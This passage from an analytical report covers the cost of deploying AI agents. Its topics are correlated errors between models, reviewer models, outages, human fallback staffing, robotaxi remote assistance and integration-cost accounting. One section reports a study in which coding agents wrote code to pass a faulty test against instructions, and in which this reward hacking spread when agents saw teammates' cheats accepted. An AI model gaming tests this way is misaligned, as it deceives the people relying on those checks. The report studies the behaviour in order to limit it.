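Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula that shows how little repetition adds:

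Effective votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of answers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar quality. At these correlations, nine answers from the same model are worth 1.2 independent votes, and nine from different models are worth 2.1. More answers from the same model could not raise its total above 1.25.

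### Errors that different models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

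Models agreed on more of their errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Agreement between two good models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although these agreement rates don't show how often both models are wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Shared errors may not fully explain why the vote scored below the best model, since Chen found that weaker models can outvote a strong one.

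Chen also looked for questions that every model gets wrong, which any system that picks one of the models' answers must also get wrong. All 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted by the correlations between pairs of models. The explanation resembles the beta-factor model, in that all the models fail together on a few questions and fail separately on the rest. Correlations between pairs don't determine how many questions are in the first group.

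The 5.2% may be too high. The best single model scored only 83.6%, which is low for problems that leading models had largely mastered by 2025, so strict automatic marking could have produced some of the shared failures. The answer format also mattered. When the models had to write their own answers to 79 science questions, they all failed on the same ten, but when they could choose from a list, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Agents' work is usually closer to writing an answer than to choosing one.

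Kohli tested nine models from seven families as judges of how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and its accuracy of 72.0% was almost the same as the best judge's 71.8%. The test counted an answer as right if it matched the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

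### A second model as reviewer

Shared errors reduce the value of having one model check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

Both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are how often each model accepts a false claim and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is what independent errors would give, and the second is the extra overlap.

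Researchers tested 15 models with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for the same family. With another type, the correlation was also lower for different families, but the share was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

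The next table uses these correlations for an agent that gets 10% of its tasks wrong. It treats a reviewer's approval of wrong work like the acceptance of a false claim, which is a simplification.

| Reviewer | Reviewer's error rate | Errors escaping per 100 tasks | Share of the agent's errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1.0 | 10% |
| Different family | 10% | 3.3 | 33% |
| Same family | 10% | 4.2 | 42% |
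| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 2.9 | 29% |

Using a reviewer from another model family helps, but halving the reviewer's error rate helps more in this example. The true overlap in errors could be larger. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge fixed claims, and they expect that errors may correlate more when one model reviews another's work.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the two share blind spots. The table supports the warning in one respect, since a firm that assumed the two err independently would expect one escaped error per 100 tasks but get three or four. Still, even the reviewer from the same model family catches more than half of the errors. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, the AI check caught far more of them than the human testers did, so human review, the realistic alternative, may be worse.

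### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that can see one another's work can also pick up bad behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Agents were told not to write code to pass the faulty test, but 7% of those working alone did.

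In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nobody to copy. A later experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. The sentence was a common cause of the cheating, and a careless sentence in a firm's standard instructions could affect its whole fleet in the same way.

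Agents also copied each other's cheating. The study consists of 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The beta-factor model can't represent failures that spread, because β is fixed. In a network, the share of linked failures depends on how many agents see each other's work, and it can grow over time. A firm could limit the spread by splitting its agents into teams with separate records, though each team would then learn less from the others' successes. Every agent in the experiments was tempted to cheat, so the results don't show how often cheating would start in everyday work.

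### How much variety helps

A second provider is most useful against outages, because the firm can see an outage and knows when to switch. Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between the failures of different providers and suggest using one as a backup for another, but their counts are small. OpenAI's developer service had an outage on 1 of the 25 days when Anthropic's did. ChatGPT, however, had one on 7 of the 29 days (24%) when Claude did, compared with 11% of days overall.

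If two providers are each down 5% of the time and fail independently, both are down 0.25% of the time. Shared infrastructure is the main threat to that independence. Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* describes a bug at Cloudflare, which sits between websites and their users, that disrupted thousands of services on 18 November 2025. In Wu's registry, cloud suppliers account for 27% of the disruptions with a stated cause. If all of those had hit both providers, β would be 27%, and both would be down 1.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.27 + (0.05 × 0.73)²).

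That figure is pessimistic because providers use different clouds. It is less than a third of the downtime with one provider, but it would still break the office's 1% standard. The 27% is uncertain because 95% of the status reports give no cause.

The backup brings this benefit only if it runs on separate systems. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents in cloud-based AI services into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Two models on the same platform could share most of these failures. A backup may also slow down or fail if many firms switch to it at once. Wu attributes 19% of the explained disruptions to overload.

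If a firm runs its own copy of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, it no longer depends on a provider's service, and the provider can't change or withdraw that copy. But the firm takes on the failures of its own hardware, and there is little public data on how often those occur. Open models don't solve the problem of shared errors either, since the 349 models on the first leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used were open.

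Adding models brings a smaller gain against wrong answers. When Chen compared three different models of similar quality with three tries by the best one, the mixed group was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate. On a set of mathematics problems where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

Checks that work differently from a model, such as automated tests, database lookups or asking a person, should be less likely to share its mistakes. On Kohli's sentence task, the nine models had 2.2 effective votes, while human annotators had 5.8 by the same measure. People still miss many errors, as the studies of reviewers found, but they are less likely to miss the same ones as the agent.

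## The cost of keeping people ready to take over

A firm that wants staff ready to take over when its agents fail together has to pay them even when the agents leave them little to do. The staff also need training and regular practice on work that agents now handle.

The clerk from the earlier examples costs $39 an hour with benefits, or $78,000 for a 2,000-hour working year, however rarely the agents fail. One day of practice a month takes 96 hours and costs $3,744. Practising on real cases gets some work done, but an agent could have handled the same cases for far less, so most of the $3,744 pays for keeping the clerk ready.

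### How many people a queue needs

The office with 100 tasks a day could spread its work over the day. Customers who phone or open a chat want an answer within minutes, so a firm has to staff for the moments when several of them arrive together. The calculation starts from the load, which is the average number of people the requests keep busy:

A = λ × h

Here λ is the number of requests per hour and h is the average number of hours each one takes. A support desk that receives 240 requests an hour, at five minutes each, has a load of 20. Twenty people would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly and people who are idle in a lull can't work ahead on the next rush.

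The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang solved this problem for telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. His formula, which planners call Erlang C, gives the chance that a request has to wait when N people are on duty:

P(wait) = [Aᴺ/N! × N/(N − A)] ÷ [Σ Aᵏ/k! + Aᴺ/N! × N/(N − A)]

The sum runs from k = 0 to N − 1, and N must be larger than A. The average wait across all requests is P(wait) × h ÷ (N − A). The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short ones and a few long ones), and that nobody gives up waiting.

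Suppose the desk's standard is that at most a quarter of customers have to wait. The desk then needs 25 people, because 29.8% of customers would wait with 24 people and 20.9% would with 25. With 25, the average wait would be about 13 seconds.

A simpler approximation, the square-root rule, gives nearly the same answer:

N ≈ A + c × √A

The constant c depends on the standard and is about 1 here. A load of 20 needs four or five people beyond the load itself, or 22% extra. A load of 2,000 needs about 45 extra people, or 2%, because the random peaks and lulls of many independent customers largely cancel out. A firm that hands most of its work to agents loses some of this economy of scale, since its smaller remaining team needs more slack per unit of work.

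### Harder cases that arrive in bursts

Suppose agents resolve 80% of the desk's requests and pass the other 48 an hour to people. Cutting the staff by 80% too, from 25 people to 5, would make 55% of customers wait, even if the remaining requests were no harder than before. The desk would need 7 people to meet its standard.

The remaining requests are usually harder, because the agents have dealt with the easy ones. Carter (2026), in *Shared Queues Are Exposing Weaknesses in Human and AI Workforce Management*, adds that customers have often explained their problem to a bot already, sometimes twice, and arrive impatient. If these requests take ten minutes each, the load is 8 instead of 4, and the desk needs 11 people. Five people can handle only 30 requests an hour, so the queue grows by 18 every hour until customers give up.

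Carter also argues that requests passed on by AI break Erlang's assumption of independent arrivals. An AI system that misreads one customer's problem or reaches the limit of a policy tends to do the same with others, so human staff get quiet spells followed by waves of work. The article doesn't measure this clustering, but it is likely because agents share failures.

Planners can adjust the square-root rule for bursts:

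N ≈ A + c × √(z × A)

Here z measures how bunched the work is. It is the variance of the number of people who would be busy if no request had to wait, divided by the average of that number. For independent arrivals, z is 1. If requests arrive in batches of five and handling times follow the same pattern as in Erlang's formula, z is 3. The desk then needs about 13 people, although the average workload has not changed.

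| Situation | Load | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 20 | 25 |
| Agents resolve 80%, the rest are average | 4 | 7 |
| Agents resolve 80%, the rest take twice as long | 8 | 11 |
| The same, arriving in batches of five | 8 | about 13 |
| Agents down | 20 | 25 |

During an outage, people must take every request the agents would have handled, so the number of extra staff needed grows in proportion to the agents' workload, not its square root. If the agents stop for an hour while 11 people are on duty, 1,200 minutes of work arrive and the staff complete 660, leaving a backlog of 540. A customer who joins the queue at the end of that hour waits about 49 minutes. When the agents return, the staff have 180 spare minutes an hour, so they need three more hours to clear the backlog. Some customers would hang up, which would shorten the queue without solving their problems.

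### Idle standby and interruptible work

To meet its standard during an outage, the desk needs 14 people beyond the 11 who handle ordinary days without bursts. If they sit idle until the agents fail, they cost $78,000 each, or $1,092,000 a year in total. The firm then employs the same 25 people as before and also pays for the agents.

The firm does much better if the 14 have other useful work that they can drop at short notice. Suppose this work is worth 80% of their pay, because people who must always be available can't take the most valuable assignments, and the agents are down 5% of the time. The firm gets back 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%, of what it pays them. Keeping them ready costs the other 24%, or about $262,000 a year.

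The other work must be able to wait for as long as the agents are down, and it can't depend on the same agents. Updating help pages can wait for an afternoon, but few departments could lend out their staff for 19 days, which is how long Anthropic's models were withdrawn. Checking the output of agents that are still running can't wait.

A firm can also pay people a retainer to be on call at home. This costs less than idle standby, but if they took an hour to start, the desk's queue would already be long by then.

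### Remote workers for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies provide some of the few published figures on how many machines one person can support. Their vehicles drive themselves but send a request to a remote worker when the software has low confidence in how to proceed. The worker usually gives advice, such as a path around an obstacle, which the software can accept or reject.

| Company | Vehicles per remote worker | Basis |
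|---|---|---|
| WeRide, China, 2024 | 10 | Company figure |
| WeRide, China, 2025 annual results | 40 | Company figure |
| Pony.ai, end of 2025 | 30 | Company target |
| Waymo, February 2026 | about 43 | Fleet divided by workers on duty |

WeRide credits the change from 10 to 40 to better remote-assistance technology and says it materially reduced labour cost per vehicle. The Pony.ai figure is a target, which the company's technology chief said it was on track to reach in the *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025). Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Not all of them are on the road at once, so each worker supports fewer than 43 moving vehicles on average.

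A company must also employ many more people than it has on duty at any one time. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so 70 posts need about 294 people before allowing for holidays and sickness. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that its remote workers take 12-hour day or night shifts. In its own letter to the senator, Waymo described training workers with classroom teaching and simulations that replay real events, and testing them separately on each kind of request. It requires every worker to recertify every six months.

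If a remote worker costs $39 an hour, going from 10 vehicles per worker to 40 cuts the cost from $3.90 to $0.98 per vehicle-hour. Going to 80 would save only another $0.49. But if every vehicle needed a one-minute check at the same moment, the last check would finish after 10 minutes with 10 vehicles per worker, 40 minutes with 40, and 80 minutes with 80. Each increase in the ratio therefore saves less money and adds more delay when many vehicles need help at once.

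These ratios also don't show how much the vehicles depend on people. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote workers step in, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo told him that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before a worker answers.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and delayed responses.

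Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. Some lights failed as early as noon, but the vehicles had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 PM, requests began to rise far above their usual volume, and some vehicles stood at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM.

At some point between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the commission's rules count as needing outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that number matches the count of stops, not vehicles. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve vehicles manually in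 at least 63 cases.

Waymo has not published the number of requests, so outsiders can't tell how large the surge was. If half of the 7,000 crossings had happened between 5 and 6 PM, and each had taken a minute of someone's time, they would have kept 58 people busy for the full hour. That is most of the 70 people Waymo reported two months later, who serve all its cities.

The surge also overwhelmed Waymo's phone line for emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 31 calls to the line between about 3 and 8 PM, totalling 2 hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stopped Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire.

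The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended its service, because stopping new rides did not remove the vehicles already in the road. SFMTA expects its count is too low, since city staff put emergency duties ahead of record-keeping. A warning had come six months earlier, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same line without getting an effective response.

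Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). The two are hard to separate, because the cars' software determines when they request help. Waymo said it had adopted the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and has since changed them. It can now mark an area as blacked out so that vehicles there request help less often, and staff get an alert when requests about dark signals rise suddenly.

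Adding remote workers might not have cleared the streets proportionally faster. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a worker might have had to free one vehicle before another could move. Erlang's formula assumes that the average time to handle a request doesn't depend on the length of the queue, but when stuck vehicles obstruct one another, a long queue makes each request slower to resolve.

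Other companies limit the demand on their remote workers during a surge. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote workers are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. Aurora said its trucks are designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers. A firm with AI agents could similarly accept less new work during an outage and have agents save their progress before they stop. It would then need fewer people on standby, provided the work can safely wait.

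Waymo's vehicles provide over 400,000 rides a week without drivers, and on ordinary days the company needs very few people to support them. Replacing drivers has continued to work, but the company had too little help available on one bad evening.

### Companies that brought people back

Some firms have found that they cut customer-service staff too far. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank apologised and let the affected staff keep their jobs, saying that its original assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors.

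The bank and the union disagreed about the number of calls, but both could be partly right. A bot can reduce the average number of calls while leaving peaks that the remaining staff can't handle. Overtime is also an expensive fallback, and a firm can't extend it far because the people who work it already work full days.

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting remote customer-service workers with flexible hours, and Siemiatkowski said customers should always be able to reach a person.

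However, Klarna kept most of the automation. In November 2025, it said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents. The flexible workers are closer to fallback staff than to a restored department, because the company can vary their hours with demand. Both companies were describing their own decisions, and two prominent cases don't show how often such cuts fail.

### Skills that fade without practice

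Even if a firm keeps enough people on standby, they can get worse at the job. Mitchell and colleagues trace this problem to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, although they must still step in when it fails. Newcomers may never learn the job. Carter makes a similar point about support staff, who used to build confidence on simple requests and now start with hard ones.

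Medicine provides some direct evidence. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four clinics in Poland that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors then did some examinations with the AI and some without. The study compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some from the three months before the system was introduced and the rest from the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

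The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the result is worrying if the AI caused it. But the study was observational and didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months, so anything else that changed between the two periods could explain the fall. The clinics did many more colonoscopies in the second period, which may have left the doctors more tired or hurried. Even the examinations with AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than doctors had found without AI in the first period. This suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed too. The study also can't show whether the effect would grow over several years or disappear with practice.

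Fallback costs more when people lose skill, because they work more slowly and more of them are needed. If the 14 people on standby at the support desk took 25% longer over each request, the desk would need 14 × 1.25, or about 18, to do the same work in an outage. At 24% of a full salary each, the four extra people would cost about $75,000 a year. A monthly day of practice for the original 14 would cost about $52,000 a year, so it would be worthwhile if it prevented the whole slowdown. Practice would be worth more if it also prevented mistakes.

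The right amount of practice is harder to work out. Pilots and nuclear plant operators train in simulators, but a firm whose agents process insurance claims may have nothing similar. It could give people a share of the real claims and compare their speed and accuracy with their earlier results. If they have become slower or less accurate, the firm's estimate of how many people it needs is out of date.

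## Adding up the system cost

A firm can't find its system cost by adding up separate estimates for checking, redoing and fallback, because the same people can do all three. When some agents fail, there is less work to check, so the checkers can do part of the work those agents would have done. Economists found similar overlaps when they tried to add up the costs that wind and solar power impose on the rest of the grid.

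### Levelised cost plus costs elsewhere

Ueckerdt, Hirth and colleagues (2013), in *System LCOE*, started from a plant's levelised cost of electricity (LCOE) and added the costs it imposes on the rest of the grid:

System LCOE = levelised cost + integration cost

Both terms are per megawatt-hour and apply to the next unit of output. Finding the integration cost takes two calculations, one with the new source and one without. The rest of the grid usually spends less in total once wind farms arrive, because it burns less fuel, so the difference in total spending would hide the burden. Ueckerdt and colleagues compare costs per megawatt-hour instead:

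Total integration cost = (A₁ − A₀) × E

Here A₀ is the average cost of power without wind, A₁ is the average cost of power from the rest of the grid once wind is added, and E is the amount of energy the rest of the grid still supplies. Suppose wind supplies 400 MWh and other plants supply 600 MWh. If the other plants' average cost rises from €70 to €80 per megawatt-hour, the integration cost is €6,000, or €15 for each megawatt-hour of wind.

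Integration costs have three parts. Profile costs arise because wind output doesn't match demand. Most other plants are still needed for calm hours but run less, so each unit they produce costs more, and some wind power arrives when nobody needs it. Balancing costs come from forecast errors, which force the operator to hold reserves and reschedule other plants at short notice. Grid costs cover new power lines and congestion when wind farms are far from customers.

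*Why Wind Is Not Coal* (Hirth, Ueckerdt and Edenhofer, 2016) gives an example for Germany. The average megawatt-hour that customers use is worth €70, but a megawatt-hour of wind power is worth only €60 because of its timing, so profile costs are €10. Forecast errors add €3. Power is worth €6 more in the south, which has two-thirds of the demand but only one-third of the turbines, and that adds €2, bringing the total to €15. A wind farm with a levelised cost of €60 would then have a System LCOE of €75, so it would cost more than the €70 that the average megawatt-hour is worth. Subtracting the €15 from the value of the power instead, which is in effect what Joskow proposed, leads to the same conclusion.

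In real grids the gap can be larger. Hirth and colleagues reviewed the published estimates and concluded in their abstract that when wind supplies 30 to 40% of electricity, a megawatt-hour of wind power can be worth 20 to 50% less than the average megawatt-hour consumed. The body of the paper gives an integration cost of €25 to €35 per megawatt-hour when power averages €70, a reduction of 35 to 50%. When wind's share is below about 10%, the cost is small and sometimes negative.

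Hirth, Ueckerdt and Edenhofer (2015), in *Integration Costs and the Value of Wind Power*, attribute the largest part of the cost to the reduced use of existing power plants, though they call the estimates highly uncertain. People often call this the cost of "backup", a word that Ueckerdt and colleagues note is controversial. The grid can close fewer existing plants than a new wind farm's output suggests, but adding the wind farm doesn't oblige anyone to build a gas plant. Fallback staff are similar. Agents may release fewer people from the old work than their output suggests, but they don't create a need for more people to do it.

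### The matching sum for agents

For a firm that uses agents, the daily system cost is

System cost = N × C + F + w × P + N × e × L

where

- N is the number of tasks a day and C is the price of computing for one task
- F is the fixed cost of setting up the agents, spread over the days they will work
- w is what a person costs for a day and P is the number of people the firm needs
- e is the share of finished tasks with an escaped error and L is the average loss from each one.

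The number of people covers checking, redoing and fallback together:

P = (N ÷ q) × [d + (1 − d) × (f + r)]

A person can do q tasks a day. The firm must still meet its service standard when up to a share d of its agents is down at once. On a day when the full share d is down, people do that share of the work by hand. They also check what the remaining agents produce and redo the share r that they reject. Checking a task takes a fraction f of the time a person needs to do it.

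The cost of fallback staff corresponds to the profile costs of wind power, and the cost of connecting agents to a firm's databases corresponds roughly to grid costs. The cost of redoing failed work resembles balancing costs. The cost of checking agents' work has no good counterpart, because electricity from a wind farm doesn't need to be checked for errors.

### The price of the 100-task office

The office in the earlier example receives 100 tasks a day and needs 10 people to do them. This estimate assumes that a person costs $400 a day, an agent's computing costs $1 a task, checking a task takes a quarter as long as doing it, and reviewers reject 10% of outputs. As before, the agents work in ten independent groups, each down 5% of the time, and the office must finish its work on 99% of days. For now, the estimate leaves out set-up and errors that reviewers miss.

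| What the sum includes | People | Cost a day | Human cost ÷ agent cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing only | 0 | $100 | 40 |
| Checking | 2.5 | $1,100 | 3.6 |
| Checking and redoing | 3.5 | $1,500 | 2.7 |
| The same, with cover for three failed groups | 5.45 | $2,280 | 1.75 |
| The same, with cover for all ten groups at once | 10 | $4,100 | 0.98 |

Agents cost $100 a day and people cost $4,000, so agents look 40 times cheaper on price alone. Checking the agents' 100 outputs takes as long as doing 25 tasks, which is a day's work for 2.5 people, and redoing 10 of them takes one more person. That brings the agents' cost to $1,500 a day.

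The office must be able to cover three failed groups to meet its standard, according to the calculation behind capacity credit. Doing those groups' 30 tasks takes 3 people. Checking the other 70 outputs takes 1.75 people and redoing the rejects takes 0.7, so the office needs 5.45 people, some of them part-time. The number of rejects varies from day to day, but 5.45 people would still finish everything on about 99.4% of days. If the office could employ only full-time staff, it would need six people and pay $2,500.

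If all the agents fail together, the office needs its original 10 people and the saving disappears. (The table charges for computing every day. Agents that are down 5% of the time would really cost about $95.)

The method of Ueckerdt and colleagues gives the cost of each usable agent task. On average, the ten groups deliver 85.5 usable tasks a day after outages and rejections, and people do the other 14.5. Those 14.5 would cost $580 at the all-human price of $40 each, but the office pays $2,180 for its staff. The $1,600 difference is the integration cost, which comes to $18.71 per usable agent task. Adding $1.17 for computing gives $19.88, so computing makes up about 6% of the total. If the agents all fail together, the same calculation gives $41.17, slightly more than the $40 a person costs per task.

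Set-up costs would reduce the saving further. In Curcio's example, a firm spends $50,000 to integrate a model. Spread over 250 working days, that is $200 a day, or twice the office's computing bill. For a firm with 10,000 tasks a day, it would add only 2 cents per task.

The loss from escaped errors could be much larger or much smaller. Excluding set-up, the office saves $1,720 a day. If 2% of finished tasks contain an error that people would not have made, an average cost of $860 per error would cancel that saving.

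### Using the spare time

The table assumes that people on standby do nothing useful until agents fail. On an average day, the agents' work and the gaps in it keep only 3.83 of the 5.45 people busy. If the rest do interruptible work worth 80% of their pay, as in the support-desk example, the office recovers $520 a day. Its cost then falls to $1,760 a day, and using people instead of agents would cost 2.3 times as much.

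The effect is greater when all the agents fail together, because more people are waiting. The office then employs 10 people but recovers about $1,980 a day, which brings the cost down to about $2,120. So even when a capacity credit of zero means a firm can't release any staff, it can still save money if it has enough other useful work that can be postponed during an outage.

### Which inputs matter most

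The next table changes one thing at a time in the version with ten independent groups, with standby time again unused.

| Change | People | Cost a day | Human cost ÷ agent cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.45 | $2,280 | 1.75 |
| Computing is free | 5.45 | $2,180 | 1.83 |
| A check takes 10% of the task's time | 4.40 | $1,860 | 2.15 |
| A check takes 50% of the task's time | 7.20 | $2,980 | 1.34 |
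| Reviewers reject 2% of outputs | 4.89 | $2,056 | 1.95 |
| Reviewers reject 30% of outputs | 6.85 | $2,840 | 1.41 |
| Each group is down 1% of the time | 4.15 | $1,760 | 2.27 |
| Each group is down 10% of the time | 6.10 | $2,540 | 1.57 |
| Work is perfect and needs no checks | 3.00 | $1,300 | 3.08 |

Making computing free would save $100 a day, while cutting the time for a check from 25% to 10% would save $420. Reducing outages from 5% to 1% would save even more. Each additional failed group the office must cover requires only 0.65 more people, because the failure frees 0.35 people from checking and redoing the group's work. Outages therefore cost a firm less if its agents need a lot of checking.

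The last row shows the cost of fallback alone. Even if the agents never made a mistake, the office would still pay three people to cover outages, so the agents would be three times cheaper than people instead of forty times cheaper. The assumption that checking takes a quarter of the task's time is close to the figure from OpenAI's GDPval study, but the other inputs are illustrative, and a firm would need to use its own.

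### Cost at a required reliability

The office's reviewers check everything, but many firms will check only the doubtful cases. READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, is the framework behind Chatrath and colleagues' study of 750 patient-record audits. It assesses an agent and its overseers as one system and looks for the cheapest oversight rule that meets a required reliability. Under the study's rule, which sends less confident verdicts to a person,

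Cost per case = computing + share reviewed × cost of a review

Reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted work + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's confidence threshold on half the cases and tested it, unchanged, on the other half. An agent qualified only if the evidence showed with 95% confidence that it met the target. Across a range of targets, when they chose the cheapest rule that just met the target on the first half, only 46% of the chosen rules qualified on the second. Aiming five percentage points higher when choosing the rule raised this to 95%.

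The open model GLM-5.2 had a rule that looked cheap because it sent only 10.9% of cases to people, the fewest of any agent. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the 76% target, but it didn't qualify because the lower confidence limit was 72.5%. Better reviewers couldn't have changed that, since they saw so few cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence levels, which didn't separate good verdicts from bad ones well enough, so it qualified only by sending every case to a person.

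Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate, but Sonnet 5 needed fewer reviews because its confidence better predicted its mistakes. The reported results imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed verdicts were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. Across all 16 agents, accuracy was almost unrelated to an agent's ability to rank its own answers by how likely they were to be right.

The published comparison uses the share of cases reviewed, not dollars. At the office's prices of $1 for computing and $10 for a check, Sonnet 5 would cost $3.96 a case and GPT-5.4 would cost $4.92, but 14.4% and 17.2% of their cases, respectively, would still end up wrong. If each error cost $100, errors would add $14.40 and $17.20 a case, more than three times the cost of computing and review combined. The audit study did not use READY's optional limit on losses from serious errors or include staff to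 cover for agents that stop working. A firm would have to add both to get the full system cost.

The study assumes that reviewers succeed 90% of the time. This also limits every rule to 90% reliability, because no agent's accepted work was right more often than that. Since the 90% is an assumption, the study also reports the minimum reviewer success rate at which each agent would qualify, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. The conclusion about GPT-5.4 therefore depends more on having competent reviewers.

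### Who should bear a shared cost

Because the office's staff share several jobs, checking has no single correct cost. The figure depends on the order in which the jobs are added to a baseline of agents that never fail. If checking and redoing are added first, they need 3.5 people, or $1,400 a day, and fallback then adds 1.95 people, or $780. If fallback is added first, it needs 3 people, or $1,200, and checking and redoing then add $980. The total is $2,180 either way. Averaging the two orders would assign $1,190 to checking and redoing and $990 to fallback, but that split is only a convention.

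Hirth and colleagues note the same problem with electricity. Profile, balancing and grid costs interact, so their sum only approximates the integration cost. Power economists have also argued for years about whether integration costs are a meaningful quantity. *System Integration Costs* (Ueckerdt and Hirth, 2021) lists several competing definitions, including any increase in operating costs and the costs beyond those of delivering the same energy on a firm, fixed schedule.

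The second definition requires the analyst to imagine a perfectly steady source. *Integration Costs* (Milligan, Hodge and colleagues, 2012), a paper from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, explains why this is hard. Studies often replace wind with a flat block that delivers the same energy evenly through the day. But the block produces in different hours from the wind farm and so saves different fuel, which means the comparison mixes the cost of variability with the value of the energy. Some experts look for a better substitute, while others think only the total costs of the two grids can be compared.

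Ueckerdt and colleagues respond by counting the difference in value as an integration cost, which they call profile costs. This makes the definition consistent, but it doesn't settle who caused the costs. Milligan and colleagues give an example in which five utilities share reserves large enough to replace their biggest generator, a 350 MW coal plant. Each holds 70 MW, which rises to 100 MW if one of them builds a 500 MW plant. The new plant requires 150 MW more reserve, but its owner supplies only 30 MW and the other four utilities supply 120 MW. Five departments that share a fallback team sized for the largest agent fleet would have the same problem.

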